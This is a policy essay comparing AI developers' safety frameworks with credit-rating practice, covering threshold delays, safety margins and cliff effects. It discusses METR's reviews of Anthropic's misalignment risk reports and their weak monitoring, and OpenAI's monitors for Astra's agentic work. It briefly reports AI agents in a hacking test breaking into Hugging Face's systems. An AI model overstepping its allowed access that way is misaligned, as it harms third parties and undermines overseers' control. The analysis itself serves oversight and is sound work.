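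Anthropic's reasons are plausible. Nobody could have written precise thresholds in 2023 for the models of 2026, and the April and July revisions settled real ambiguities. But both times Anthropic chose the reading that made the threshold harder to reach, and the threshold binds Anthropic itself. The evidence against a suspicious interpretation is that Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the research threshold, even under the narrower wording. The revisions may still have delayed that announcement.

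Rating agencies also revise their criteria, but anyone can later compare the new grades with defaults. An AI framework could get part of the same protection if, whenever a developer reworded a threshold, it had to assess its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both results.

### How close to two?

Research automation also provides the strongest evidence that designation has been slow. In its public risk report of 14 August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied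 a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

Measurements this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's own estimate in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement showed that Anthropic thought it was below the threshold, but not how close it was.

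In early November Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. If the August evidence was good enough for a designation, the delay was 88 days.

Whether it was good enough is debatable. Anthropic's definition covers a doubling that the company observes "or expects", so it can decide early. But measuring a pace takes months, and a few strong months may reflect more computing power or luck. A precautionary rule like the one Anthropic used for biology would have settled the question in August, because the company said it could not rule out a factor of two.

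### METR's reviews of the low-risk claims

Twice in 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but found the company's argument inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

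The October review concerned misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic had just raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating out of caution, partly because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought "low" was the best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring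 look weaker than the public evidence did.

The review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

A risk rating that depends mainly on models' limited ability goes out of date quickly, because each more capable model weakens the case for it. The review covers the models Anthropic had in July. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, the rating could stay at "low" after the risk had risen, and neither Anthropic nor its reviewers would have a clear signal to change it.

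### Moves to a lower tier

Rating agencies are slow to change ratings in both directions, and S&P was even later to upgrade than to downgrade. AI developers have given little sign of how they would handle moving a model to a lower tier, and neither Anthropic's changelog nor OpenAI's announcements about Astra include an example. The nearest case is the 2024 checkpoint, where Anthropic reduced the consequences of an ability without reclassifying a model.

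This may only mean that no model has warranted a lower tier, but it may also mean that nobody checks. Developers placed Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex in their tiers because they were unsure how dangerous the models were, and later evidence could in principle have shown that one of them was harmless. But a developer gains little from studying an old model when its successor needs the same safeguards.

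There are too few cases to settle the question. The table contains five in which a developer applied a higher tier, counting Astra once and leaving out Google's early warning. Even if none of the five was ever reversed, the true reversal rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### What so few cases can show

There is even less evidence on delay. OpenAI's 26 days and Anthropic's 88 are the only intervals with usable start and end dates. Averaging them would be meaningless because OpenAI's interval starts when the company itself concluded that Astra might be Critical, while Anthropic's starts with a report in which the company denied having reached the threshold.

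The record also leaves out the worst possible cases, in which a model crosses a threshold and nobody notices. When a rating agency misses a company's decline, the default exposes the mistake, as Enron's did. A missed threshold may lead to no such event, because severe harms are rare even when the risk is real. The known cases are therefore the ones in which a developer ran a test, understood the result and announced it.

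These few cases are enough to show that developers do not always wait for proof, since three of the five higher tiers began as precautions. Anthropic's November filing also shows that developers do not always reword a threshold to avoid crossing it. The usual length of the delay is unknown, but developers could make it measurable by publishing three dates with every designation: when a test first suggested a crossing, when the company decided, and when it last changed the threshold's wording.

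## How far below a threshold to act

A rating that is slow to change does less harm if the agency warns investors that a change may be coming. Agencies have published such warnings alongside their ratings since the early 1990s. An AI developer can get a similar effect by setting a safety margin below a capability threshold and treating any model within that margin as if it had crossed the threshold. The agencies' experience gives some idea of how much early warnings help, and a short calculation shows how wide the margin would need to be.

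### Outlooks and watchlists

An outlook is an agency's opinion of where a rating will probably move over about the next 18 months. Nearly all outlooks are positive, negative or stable. A watchlist entry is more urgent. Moody's puts a company on review when it thinks the company's credit quality may already have changed enough to justify a new rating, and it aims to decide within 90 days. S&P Global Ratings' watchlist, CreditWatch, is for ratings with at least a one-in-two chance of changing within 90 days.

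*The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks* (Hamilton, 2006) followed 7,431 bond issuers that Moody's rated between 1995 and 2005. Of the reviews for downgrade, 60.9% ended in a downgrade. Moody's downgraded 73% of the companies on review within a year, including downgrades made after the review had closed. Outlooks predicted poorly over the next few months but much better beyond a year.

Agencies are reluctant to move a rating all the way at once, so one downgrade is likely to follow another. Outlooks and reviews partly make up for this by warning investors. When Hamilton took these warnings into account, the pattern of successive downgrades almost disappeared, so investors who followed the warnings already had most of the available information about the next rating change.

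According to *Confidence sets for continuous time rating*, Hamilton and Cantor found in 2004 that outlooks had highly significant effects on the chance of a rating change. In the later study, Hamilton tested whether outlooks also helped to predict default. The test lowered a company's rating by two notches if it was on review for downgrade and by one if it had a negative outlook, and raised it in the same way for positive signals. These adjustments increased five-year accuracy, on a measure similar to the Gini ratio, from 66.2% to 71.1%. Hamilton chose them after seeing the data, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, although Altman and Rijken had independently arrived at similar adjustments.

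Hilscher and Wilson, however, found in *Credit Ratings and Credit Risk* that outlooks made little difference when they compared ratings with a separate failure model. This is compatible with Hamilton's result, which came from comparing Moody's ratings with and without the warnings. A gain of five points is useful to someone who has only the ratings, but ratings could improve by that much and still do worse than the model.

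Moody's used reviews least for the companies whose condition changes fastest. Among companies rated Caa, near the bottom of its scale, 47.4% of observations had a negative outlook and only 5.8% were on review for downgrade. Moody's policy allows it to downgrade such companies without a review, because they can deteriorate or default before a review finishes. A developer whose models improve quickly has the same difficulty, because a 90-day warning is of little use if the model crosses the threshold in 60 days.

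### Gaps between ratings and market prices

Investors can also compare a rating with market prices. A market-implied rating is the grade whose typical price matches the price of a company's bonds, shares or credit default swaps. For example, if Moody's rates a company Baa1, but insuring its debt costs as much as it typically does for companies rated Baa3 (Moody's equivalent of BBB-), the company's market-implied rating is two notches below its actual rating.

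The gap was much wider for Lehman Brothers. In early 2008 Moody's rated it A1, while its bonds, shares and swaps implied ratings of around Baa2, Baa3 and Ba1, according to *Market-implied ratings and their divergence from credit ratings* (Hasan, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The implied ratings were four to six notches below Moody's rating, and Ba1 is speculative grade.

Hasan and colleagues examined 1,898 American companies, 155 of which defaulted, from 2002 to 2014. When markets were more pessimistic than Moody's, default within six months was more likely than the rating alone would suggest. The gap between the market's view and the rating also helped predict default three years ahead, a horizon at which the rating no longer added predictive power. The gap was most informative for companies that few analysts followed and during the 2008 financial crisis.

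But gaps between market-implied ratings and Moody's ratings are common. At least one of the three markets was more pessimistic than Moody's in more than half of the monthly observations, though all three were more pessimistic in only 5.3%. No market did better than Moody's on both missed defaults and false warnings. Ratings implied by bonds and shares missed fewer defaults but gave more false warnings (12.7% and 13.9%, compared with 8.8% for Moody's). Ratings implied by swaps gave fewer false warnings (4.7%) but missed slightly more defaults.

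Moody's seems to allow for this. Hasan and colleagues found that it was more likely to issue a negative outlook or start a review when the gap was wide or several markets agreed, and less likely when the markets contradicted each other or a signal had recently reversed. Moody's says in a filing with the American securities regulator that it reviews market opinions to look for changes in credit quality but does not use them as inputs to its ratings.

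AI models have no such market price, but a framework could use an outside evaluator's estimate the way Moody's uses prices. If the evaluator's estimate differed greatly from the developer's, the developer would have to review the model's tier within a fixed time, though the gap would not decide the outcome. This would give outsiders some influence over when a developer reassesses a model, which is now mostly the developer's choice.

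### Calculating a trigger

S&P's one-in-two rule for CreditWatch is a probability trigger. Whether one in two is the right level for an AI developer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If the developer acts and the model has not crossed the threshold, it pays for safeguards that it did not yet need. If it waits and the model has crossed, people use a dangerous model without adequate protection. When p is the probability that the model has crossed, acting is better on average if:

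p × (cost of a missed crossing) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the expected harm from acting equals the expected harm from waiting when the chance of a crossing is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should therefore act once the chance reaches 10%. A trigger of 50% would be right only if both mistakes were equally harmful.

The following example uses hypothetical numbers to turn this probability into a test score. The threshold is a score of 100, and the test has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 points, equally likely in either direction. The developer's models improve by 2 points a month, and new safeguards take three months to install after a test.

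With normally distributed errors, there is a 10% chance that the true score is more than 1.28 standard deviations, or 6.4 points, above the measured one. A model that scores 93.6 today therefore has a 10% chance of having already crossed the threshold of 100. The developer's models will gain another 6 points during the three months of installation, so the developer has to start installation at a measured score of 100 − 6.4 − 6, or about 87.6.

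| Assumptions | Margin for error | Margin for growth | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.4 | 6 | 87.6 |
| Test error doubles to 10 points | 12.8 | 6 | 81.2 |
| Growth doubles to 4 points a month | 6.4 | 12 | 81.6 |
| Error and growth both double | 12.8 | 12 | 75.2 |
| A missed crossing costs 99 times a false alarm | 11.6 | 6 | 82.4 |
| Both mistakes cost the same | 0 | 6 | 94.0 |
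| Safeguards take one month to install | 6.4 | 2 | 91.6 |

Treating a missed crossing as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than nine times, lowers the trigger by about 5 points, a smaller change than doubling the test error or the rate of growth would cause. People who disagree widely about how bad a missed crossing would be may therefore still roughly agree on the margin. They would have more reason to argue about test quality and the pace of progress.

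The cost ratio does matter if it falls far enough. A developer that considered only its own costs might treat the two mistakes as about equally bad and wait until 94 to act. Stating the ratio in the framework would let outsiders see whether the developer had ignored the harm to them.

The calculation also leaves out two common problems. First, tests tend to underestimate the abilities of AI models. If a test typically missed 4 points, the trigger would fall by another 4 points to 83.6. Second, the developer may not test again for months. Suppose a model scores 87, just below the uncorrected trigger of 87.6, and the next test is three months away. By the time the developer has run that test and installed safeguards, six months will have passed and its models will probably score about 99. To keep the risk at 10%, the margin has to cover the interval between tests as well as the installation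 time. The trigger is then 81.6 with a test every three months and 75.6 with one every six.

A developer can narrow the margin without accepting more risk. Averaging two independent tests with the same 5-point error reduces the error to about 3.5 points and raises the trigger from 87.6 to 89.5. Preparing the safeguards in advance helps more, since cutting installation from three months to one raises the trigger from 87.6 to 91.6.

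### Anthropic's buffer and test intervals

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

Anthropic's original framework provided for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold, and at that rate the buffer would last about ten months. If progress ran at double the pace, it would last about five. A buffer measured in computing power therefore gives a developer less time when progress speeds up, which is when the developer is most likely to need it.

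Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024. It still considered a precise buffer "an aspirational goal" but thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a confident figure. It instead required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change their performance.

Anthropic had a point that the margin is hard to set precisely. The same increase in computing power may improve one dangerous ability a little and another a lot, and a test result cannot easily show how much more computing power a model would need to cross a threshold. But greater uncertainty calls for a wider margin. In the calculation above, doubling the test error lowers the trigger by 6.4 points. A developer that doubted whether six was the right number could have chosen a larger one and reduced it as its tests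 improved. "Sufficiently far" is more flexible, but outsiders can't tell from the phrase whether the distance has shrunk.

The same revision lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six. A fourfold increase in effective computing power would also prompt an assessment. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to run frequent tests instead of running more thorough ones and improving their methods.

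Testing less often to allow time for better methods makes sense only when the existing tests are poor and the extra time greatly improves them. With the illustrative figures, three more months between assessments add 6 points to the margin. If the test error was 5 points, better methods would have to reduce it to about 0.3 to make up for the delay, which is hardly possible. If the error was 10 points, reducing it to 5.3 would be enough.

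The computing-power condition limits the damage from a longer interval. At ninefold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes seven to eight months, so the six-month condition would usually apply first. At double that pace, it takes less than four months, so assessments would come sooner without any change to the rules.

Anthropic's current framework similarly calls for both risk reports every three to six months and a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research, but does not define any.

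### Alerts and thresholds that cannot be ruled out

Google DeepMind uses early warning tests with alert levels below its critical ones. An alert signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the alert level has to allow for growth in capability as well as error. An alert is similar to a place on a credit watchlist, because a model that sets one off, as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did, keeps its formal classification while the developer examines it more closely. The right alert level depends on how fast models improve, so Google would need to lower it if its models began to improve faster.

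OpenAI and Anthropic have acted when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This rule also creates a margin, but its width depends on how much confidence "ruling out" requires. In the illustrative example, a developer would act at a score of about 92 if it wanted 95% confidence, and at about 88 if it wanted 99%. Neither company has specified a percentage in its announcements.

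The rule also covers only the model's capability on the day of the test. A model with a score of 93.6 has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold that day. If the developer then needs three months to install safeguards and its models keep improving, the chance will rise to about 47% in that time. A developer that waits until it cannot rule out a crossing therefore acts early enough only if it can install safeguards almost at once.

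When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it started preparing and also paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It monitored all of Astra's agentic work, including during training and evaluation. A pause can replace the growth margin because nobody uses the model without protection while the developer installs safeguards. But the pause has to cover every risky activity, and it becomes harder to impose once customers depend on the model.

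OpenAI had given itself more time to prepare in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing, and it first treated a model as High the following month. The June announcement resembled a negative outlook, since it warned of a likely change without applying the higher tier to any model.

### False alarms and what a tier means

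A wide margin produces many false alarms. In the example, a developer that acts at 87.6 estimates that a model with exactly that score has only a 10% chance of being over the threshold when the safeguards are ready. By a strict count, nine out of ten alarms at that score would be false. If the developer announced a higher tier each time, customers and governments might stop taking the tier seriously, and its own staff might resent restrictions that seemed unnecessary.

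The credit evidence suggests that people can tolerate frequent warnings. Negative outlooks and reviews for downgrade made up 27% of Hamilton's observations, and almost four in ten reviews for downgrade ended without a downgrade. Yet investors still reacted to reviews. Ratings implied by credit default swaps moved by about one notch around the announcement of a review, with roughly half of the move coming in the ten days afterward. They moved by only a fifth of a notch for negative outlooks, so investors also distinguished between strong and weak warnings.

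Some warnings that look false because no downgrade followed may have helped prevent one. *The roles of rating outlooks*, which covers S&P's ratings from 1981 to 2015, concludes that negative outlooks led some companies to improve their finances and avoid a downgrade. Hasan and colleagues also studied companies whose three market-implied ratings were all at least two notches below their Moody's rating. They found that those Moody's did not downgrade over the next year became more profitable than comparable companies and cut their short-term debt and investment. This comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because it excludes the companies that Moody's did downgrade, and with them many of those that failed to recover.

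This defence applies only partly to AI. A warning may lead a developer to block dangerous requests or restrict access, in which case the absence of harm wouldn't show that the alarm was false. But a warning doesn't reduce a model's capabilities the way it can reduce a company's debt.

A better defence of acting early is that capability rises steadily. In the example, a developer that acts at 87.6 has its safeguards ready after three months, and its models will probably cross the threshold about three months after that. Most of its false alarms therefore put safeguards in place about three months before they are needed. Infrequent testing lengthens this gap. With a test every six months and a trigger of 75.6, the safeguards would be ready about nine months early.

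The loss of meaning is a more serious objection, but rating agencies avoid this loss by keeping the warning separate from the rating. A BBB company on review for downgrade is still rated BBB. AI developers have often merged the two by placing models in the higher tier as a precaution, so the same label covers models known to have crossed the threshold and models that only might have. A framework could instead record a model as below High but with High safeguards, and include the developer's estimate of the chance that it has crossed the threshold. The precaution would be just as strong, and High would keep its original meaning.

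Moody's also has to close every review by changing or confirming the rating. The evidence behind Anthropic's precaution for Claude Opus 4 was still ambiguous nine months later. A deadline would have required Anthropic to publish its current estimate and either keep the precaution or explain why it was no longer necessary, though it could not have produced better evidence.

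## What a tier change should trigger

A safety margin determines when a developer acts, but the framework also has to specify how much changes at that point. In credit markets, too much has often changed at once. A small change that crosses a tier boundary can have a large, sudden consequence, known as a cliff effect. Economists have traced several ways a downgrade of one or two notches can cause one.

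### Forced sales

American insurance companies hold about a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds. Their regulators limit how many speculative-grade bonds they can own or make them hold more capital against those bonds. So when a bond's rating falls below BBB-, many of its owners want to sell at the same time. The most likely buyers would be other insurers, but they face the same rules.

Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, studied 1,179 bonds that fell to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. They tracked each bond's price from 20 weeks before the downgrade to 20 weeks after, allowing for general movements in interest rates, bond markets and share prices. The price should fall and stay down if a downgrade only reveals bad news, but fall too far and then recover if rules are forcing owners to sell.

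The typical bond traded about 10% below its expected price from two weeks before the downgrade until four weeks after it, but the shortfall had shrunk to about 2% by week 20. Ellul and colleagues compared these bonds with others that had been downgraded to BBB-, which was also bad news but left them investment grade. The prices of the BBB- bonds fell by less than 4% and stayed down. Investors who bought the fallen bonds in the first five weeks and sold them about three months later earned a median of roughly 6% more than expected.

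Other results also point to the rules as the cause. Insurers with little spare capital were more likely to sell. Bonds held mainly by such insurers fell by more than 14% in the five weeks after the downgrade, compared with less than 8% for bonds held by stronger ones. The downgrades can't have been much of a surprise either, since 96% of the bonds were rated BBB or BBB- beforehand.

Prices dropped even though insurers sold only a modest share of their holdings, because few other investors were ready to buy. In a later version of the paper, Ellul and colleagues report that the effect appears larger when insurers are in distress and other buyers are short of capital. Even a crisis does not always lead to forced selling. *Gambling for recovery*, a study of insurers during the market crash of March 2020, found no clear evidence that they sold in a hurry, and they began to buy risky assets as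 prices fell.

### Contract triggers

A private contract can create a cliff without any regulator's involvement. AIG, an American insurer, had sold credit default swaps on mortgage-linked securities, and many of its contracts required it to hand over more collateral if its own rating fell. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P lowered AIG's rating by three notches, and Moody's and Fitch lowered theirs by two. AIG estimated that it needed more than $20 billion at short notice, for collateral and for payments on contracts that its counterparties could now end. It could not raise the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

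All three agencies still rated AIG comfortably above speculative grade, so its trouble didn't come from crossing the investment-grade line. The downgrade was only one cause, because the securities had been losing value for months and AIG had already handed over billions. But the contracts required the most cash just when AIG was least able to borrow it.

### Downgrades that make default more likely

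*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2013) models this kind of loop. In the model, a company pays more interest when its rating falls, which makes default more likely, and the agency has to account for this when it chooses the rating.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a company owes $100 million and defaults if its yearly earnings don't cover the interest. Its earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 million and $25 million. It pays 6% interest if it is rated BBB and 9% if it is rated BB, and the agency gives BBB to companies with less than a 10% chance of default. Either rating would be accurate, because the company owes $6 million in interest and has a 5% chance of default if it is rated BBB, but owes $9 million and has a 20% chance of default if it is rated BB.

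Now suppose the company's prospects worsen slightly, and the whole range of earnings shifts down by $1.1 million. At the old interest rate, the chance of default would be 10.5%, just over the limit. The agency has to downgrade the company, the interest rate rises, and the chance of default jumps to 25.5%. The bad news adds 5.5 points to the chance of default, and the downgrade adds another 15. Manso concludes that a small shock can cause a downgrade of several notches, or immediate default, even when the agency's ratings are accurate. An agency should therefore consider how its ratings affect a borrower's survival as well as how accurate they are.

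AI frameworks mostly avoid this loop because stronger safeguards don't make a model more dangerous. Competition could still create a weaker version of it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 rewrite that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason to worry about tier changes that require long pauses, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the argument and acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

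### Borrowers close to a boundary

Companies also change their behaviour before a rating changes. Darren Kisgen's *Credit Ratings and Capital Structure* (2006) compared companies whose ratings had a plus or minus, which put them close to another letter grade, with companies in the middle of a grade. Companies near an upgrade and companies near a downgrade both issued less debt relative to equity, by about 1% of their total assets a year. Ordinary theories of how companies choose between debt and equity don't predict this, but it makes sense if moving to a different letter grade brings a sudden gain or loss.

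This response to a cliff is fairly healthy, because a company that borrows less is safer. An AI developer near a capability threshold has fewer good options. The threshold depends on what the model can do, so adding safeguards won't keep the model below it. To stay below it, the developer has to limit the model's abilities, which reduces the danger, or else test the model less thoroughly or change the threshold, neither of which does.

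### Why delayed ratings fall further

Slow rating changes make cliff effects larger. *Sovereign credit ratings*, by Kiff, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, explains that the rules agencies use to keep ratings stable can "bottle up" downgrades, making them more extreme when they come. Between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2010, six countries with investment-grade ratings lost three or more notches within 12 months. Moody's lowered Iceland by seven notches, from Aaa to Baa1, and Greece by six, from A1 to Ba1, which is speculative grade.

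Under the rule that Altman and Rijken fitted to S&P's ratings, a company whose quality is 1.7 notches below its rating keeps the rating, because the gap is too small to act on. If its quality then falls another two notches, the gap reaches 3.7, and the rating drops by 70% of that, or about 2.6 notches, in a single move. A rating that had followed the company's quality all along would have fallen by 1.7 notches and later by 2.

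In a 2013 paper, Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher found that through-the-cycle ratings were steadier at first than point-in-time ratings, but were prone to cliffs and worse at predicting default. The later study of banks' own ratings, however, found no trade-off between stability and accuracy. The three researchers also tested ratings based on how a borrower would fare under severe stress. These went about halfway towards reducing the cliffs, although an agency could still delay a change. An AI developer does something similar when it bases a model's tier on what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model instead of on how ordinary customers use it.

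Kiff adds that downgrades generally have little effect on borrowing costs. Downgrades to below investment grade have some effect, but warnings of a coming downgrade have more. Investors who have been warned can spread their reaction over weeks, unless a rule makes them wait for the downgrade.

### A score of 99 and a score of 101

Suppose an AI framework has a threshold at a score of 100, and one model scores 99 and another 101. If the test has a typical error of 5 points, there is a 39% chance that the lower-scoring model is the more capable one, so a sensible framework would treat them almost alike.

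The table compares three ways of setting safeguards for them, using invented costs. Full safeguards cost $22 million and basic ones $2 million, and all three provide full safeguards at scores of 100 or above.

| Design | Cost at 80 | Cost at 99 | Cost at 101 | Saved by scoring 99 instead of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, at 100 | $2m | $2m | $22m | $20m |
| Four equal steps, at 70, 80, 90 and 100 | $12m | $17m | $22m | $5m |
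| Gradual rise from 60 to 100 | $12m | $21.5m | $22m | $0.5m |

With a single step, a score two points lower can save the developer $20 million. The developer could lower the score that much without cheating, by giving the model fewer attempts at each task, using weaker tools or dropping a task whose scoring is open to dispute. It could also repeat the test. A model whose true score is 101 will score below 100 on 42% of runs, so three runs give an 81% chance of at least one score below 100. On the gradual scale, the same methods would save half a million dollars, which probably isn't worth the embarrassment if someone found out.

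Under the gradual scale, a developer spends $12 million instead of $2 million on safeguards for a model that scores 80. As with a safety margin, if its models keep improving, it would have had to spend most of the extra $10 million later anyway.

A bigger difficulty is that some safeguards don't work when they are only partly in place. A developer can gradually increase how much of a model's activity it monitors, how often it tests and how carefully it vets customers before giving them access to risky functions. But if it isolates nine of its ten research clusters from the internet, an attacker can use the tenth. A framework can increase monitoring, testing and vetting gradually, and require safeguards like isolation to be fully in place before a model reaches the threshold.

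### What the Critical designation set off at OpenAI

The best test of these ideas so far came after 7 August 2026, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, and suggested that no leading developer had done this over cyber risks before.

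Security during development changed most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that work involving Astra needed the company's strictest protections, including stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code. OpenAI moved safety research to more secure systems first. Eleven days after the finding, many jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them.

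Monitoring of Astra's agentic work went further than OpenAI's rule for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered tool use only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. Simple detectors check each token as the model produces it and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

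It is less clear how much the designation delayed training, because OpenAI was dealing with another problem at the same time. During a test of hacking skills, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and later described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident. Yet Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause therefore can't be attributed to the tier alone. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

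The designation affected customers mainly by limiting what they could do with Astra. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and then to people doing defensive work through the Daybreak Blue access programme. In tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

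This was a real change, and OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But Astra was on sale 27 days after the first warning, and the change was smaller than the move from High to Critical suggests, because OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February and already adjusted its monitoring to a model's capability within the High tier. In practice, its safeguards increased in several steps, although its framework shows only two.

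The designation is also evidence that developers don't always avoid burdensome thresholds. OpenAI had a release to protect and could have run more tests before announcing anything. It may have helped that the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk but sets no minimum pause, so the company knew it could end the delay by putting those safeguards in place.

### Anthropic's late change to a security standard

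Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. This change fits the theory of cliffs better.

The change concerned insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model or whose accounts a thief might take over. The standard had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined in a footnote as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered insiders without such access.

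Anthropic justified this by citing the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting help from an unprotected model, and they are more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it. The threshold for automated research concerned an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which involves no theft. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its update log.

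The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a post of 23 May 2025, collected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. Greenblatt pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the access described in the footnote. If most technical staff did, the change was large. Criminal groups often break into a company by hacking an employee, so a standard that ignores well-placed employees may not stop the outside attackers it is meant for. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models that could greatly speed up AI research and would be well worth stealing.

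Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about weapons, and thought that most other developers had worse policies. Greenblatt mainly objected that Anthropic changed the security standard a week before it applied, which seemed unnecessary if the company already met it. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic might have been breaching its own policy, though outsiders had no way to check. There were also possible innocent explanations, for example that temporary measures had met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up.

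Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Greenblatt, partly defended late changes. He argued that a developer that writes a policy years ahead will understand the risks better by the time the policy applies, and may then honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that safety policies are useful largely because people can criticise them in advance, which a change in the final week prevents. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted this and suggested that policies set a period for public comment before any change takes effect.

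A later account by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, suggests that deadline pressure was important (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Some staff had believed that ASL-3 meant protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access, while others thought it meant something much easier. Karnofsky considers the harder goal unrealistic in the time available. This suggests that one plausible reading of the old standard could not be met by May, and that the options were to delay the model, find temporary measures or settle on the easier reading. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy, since the old wording was ambiguous.

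OpenAI had described the required result in general terms, so it could adjust its safeguards without changing its framework. Anthropic's standard specified which attackers its safeguards had to stop. This made the standard easier to check and made the change visible, whereas a vaguer standard could have been weakened without anyone noticing.

### Why Anthropic stopped fixing lists of future controls

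Anthropic's original framework defined the safeguards for the first levels in detail and postponed those for ASL-4 and above. The company moved away from this plan in stages. The October 2024 version specified the results that ASL-3 safeguards had to achieve instead of listing particular measures. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching it, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

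The February 2026 version ended the practice for future capabilities because Anthropic had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". The framework now describes what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover. For instance, a developer whose models can help a novice make known weapons should make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The framework lists measures that will probably be necessary but lets the developer choose others.

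Another problem, besides rigidity, was that one company might not have been able to put in place the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at the higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest level on RAND's security scale is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

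Karnofsky describes how this affected the staff. Preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, while the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". They could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve security bit by bit and hope the threshold was far away. Yet Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without something like a long pause.

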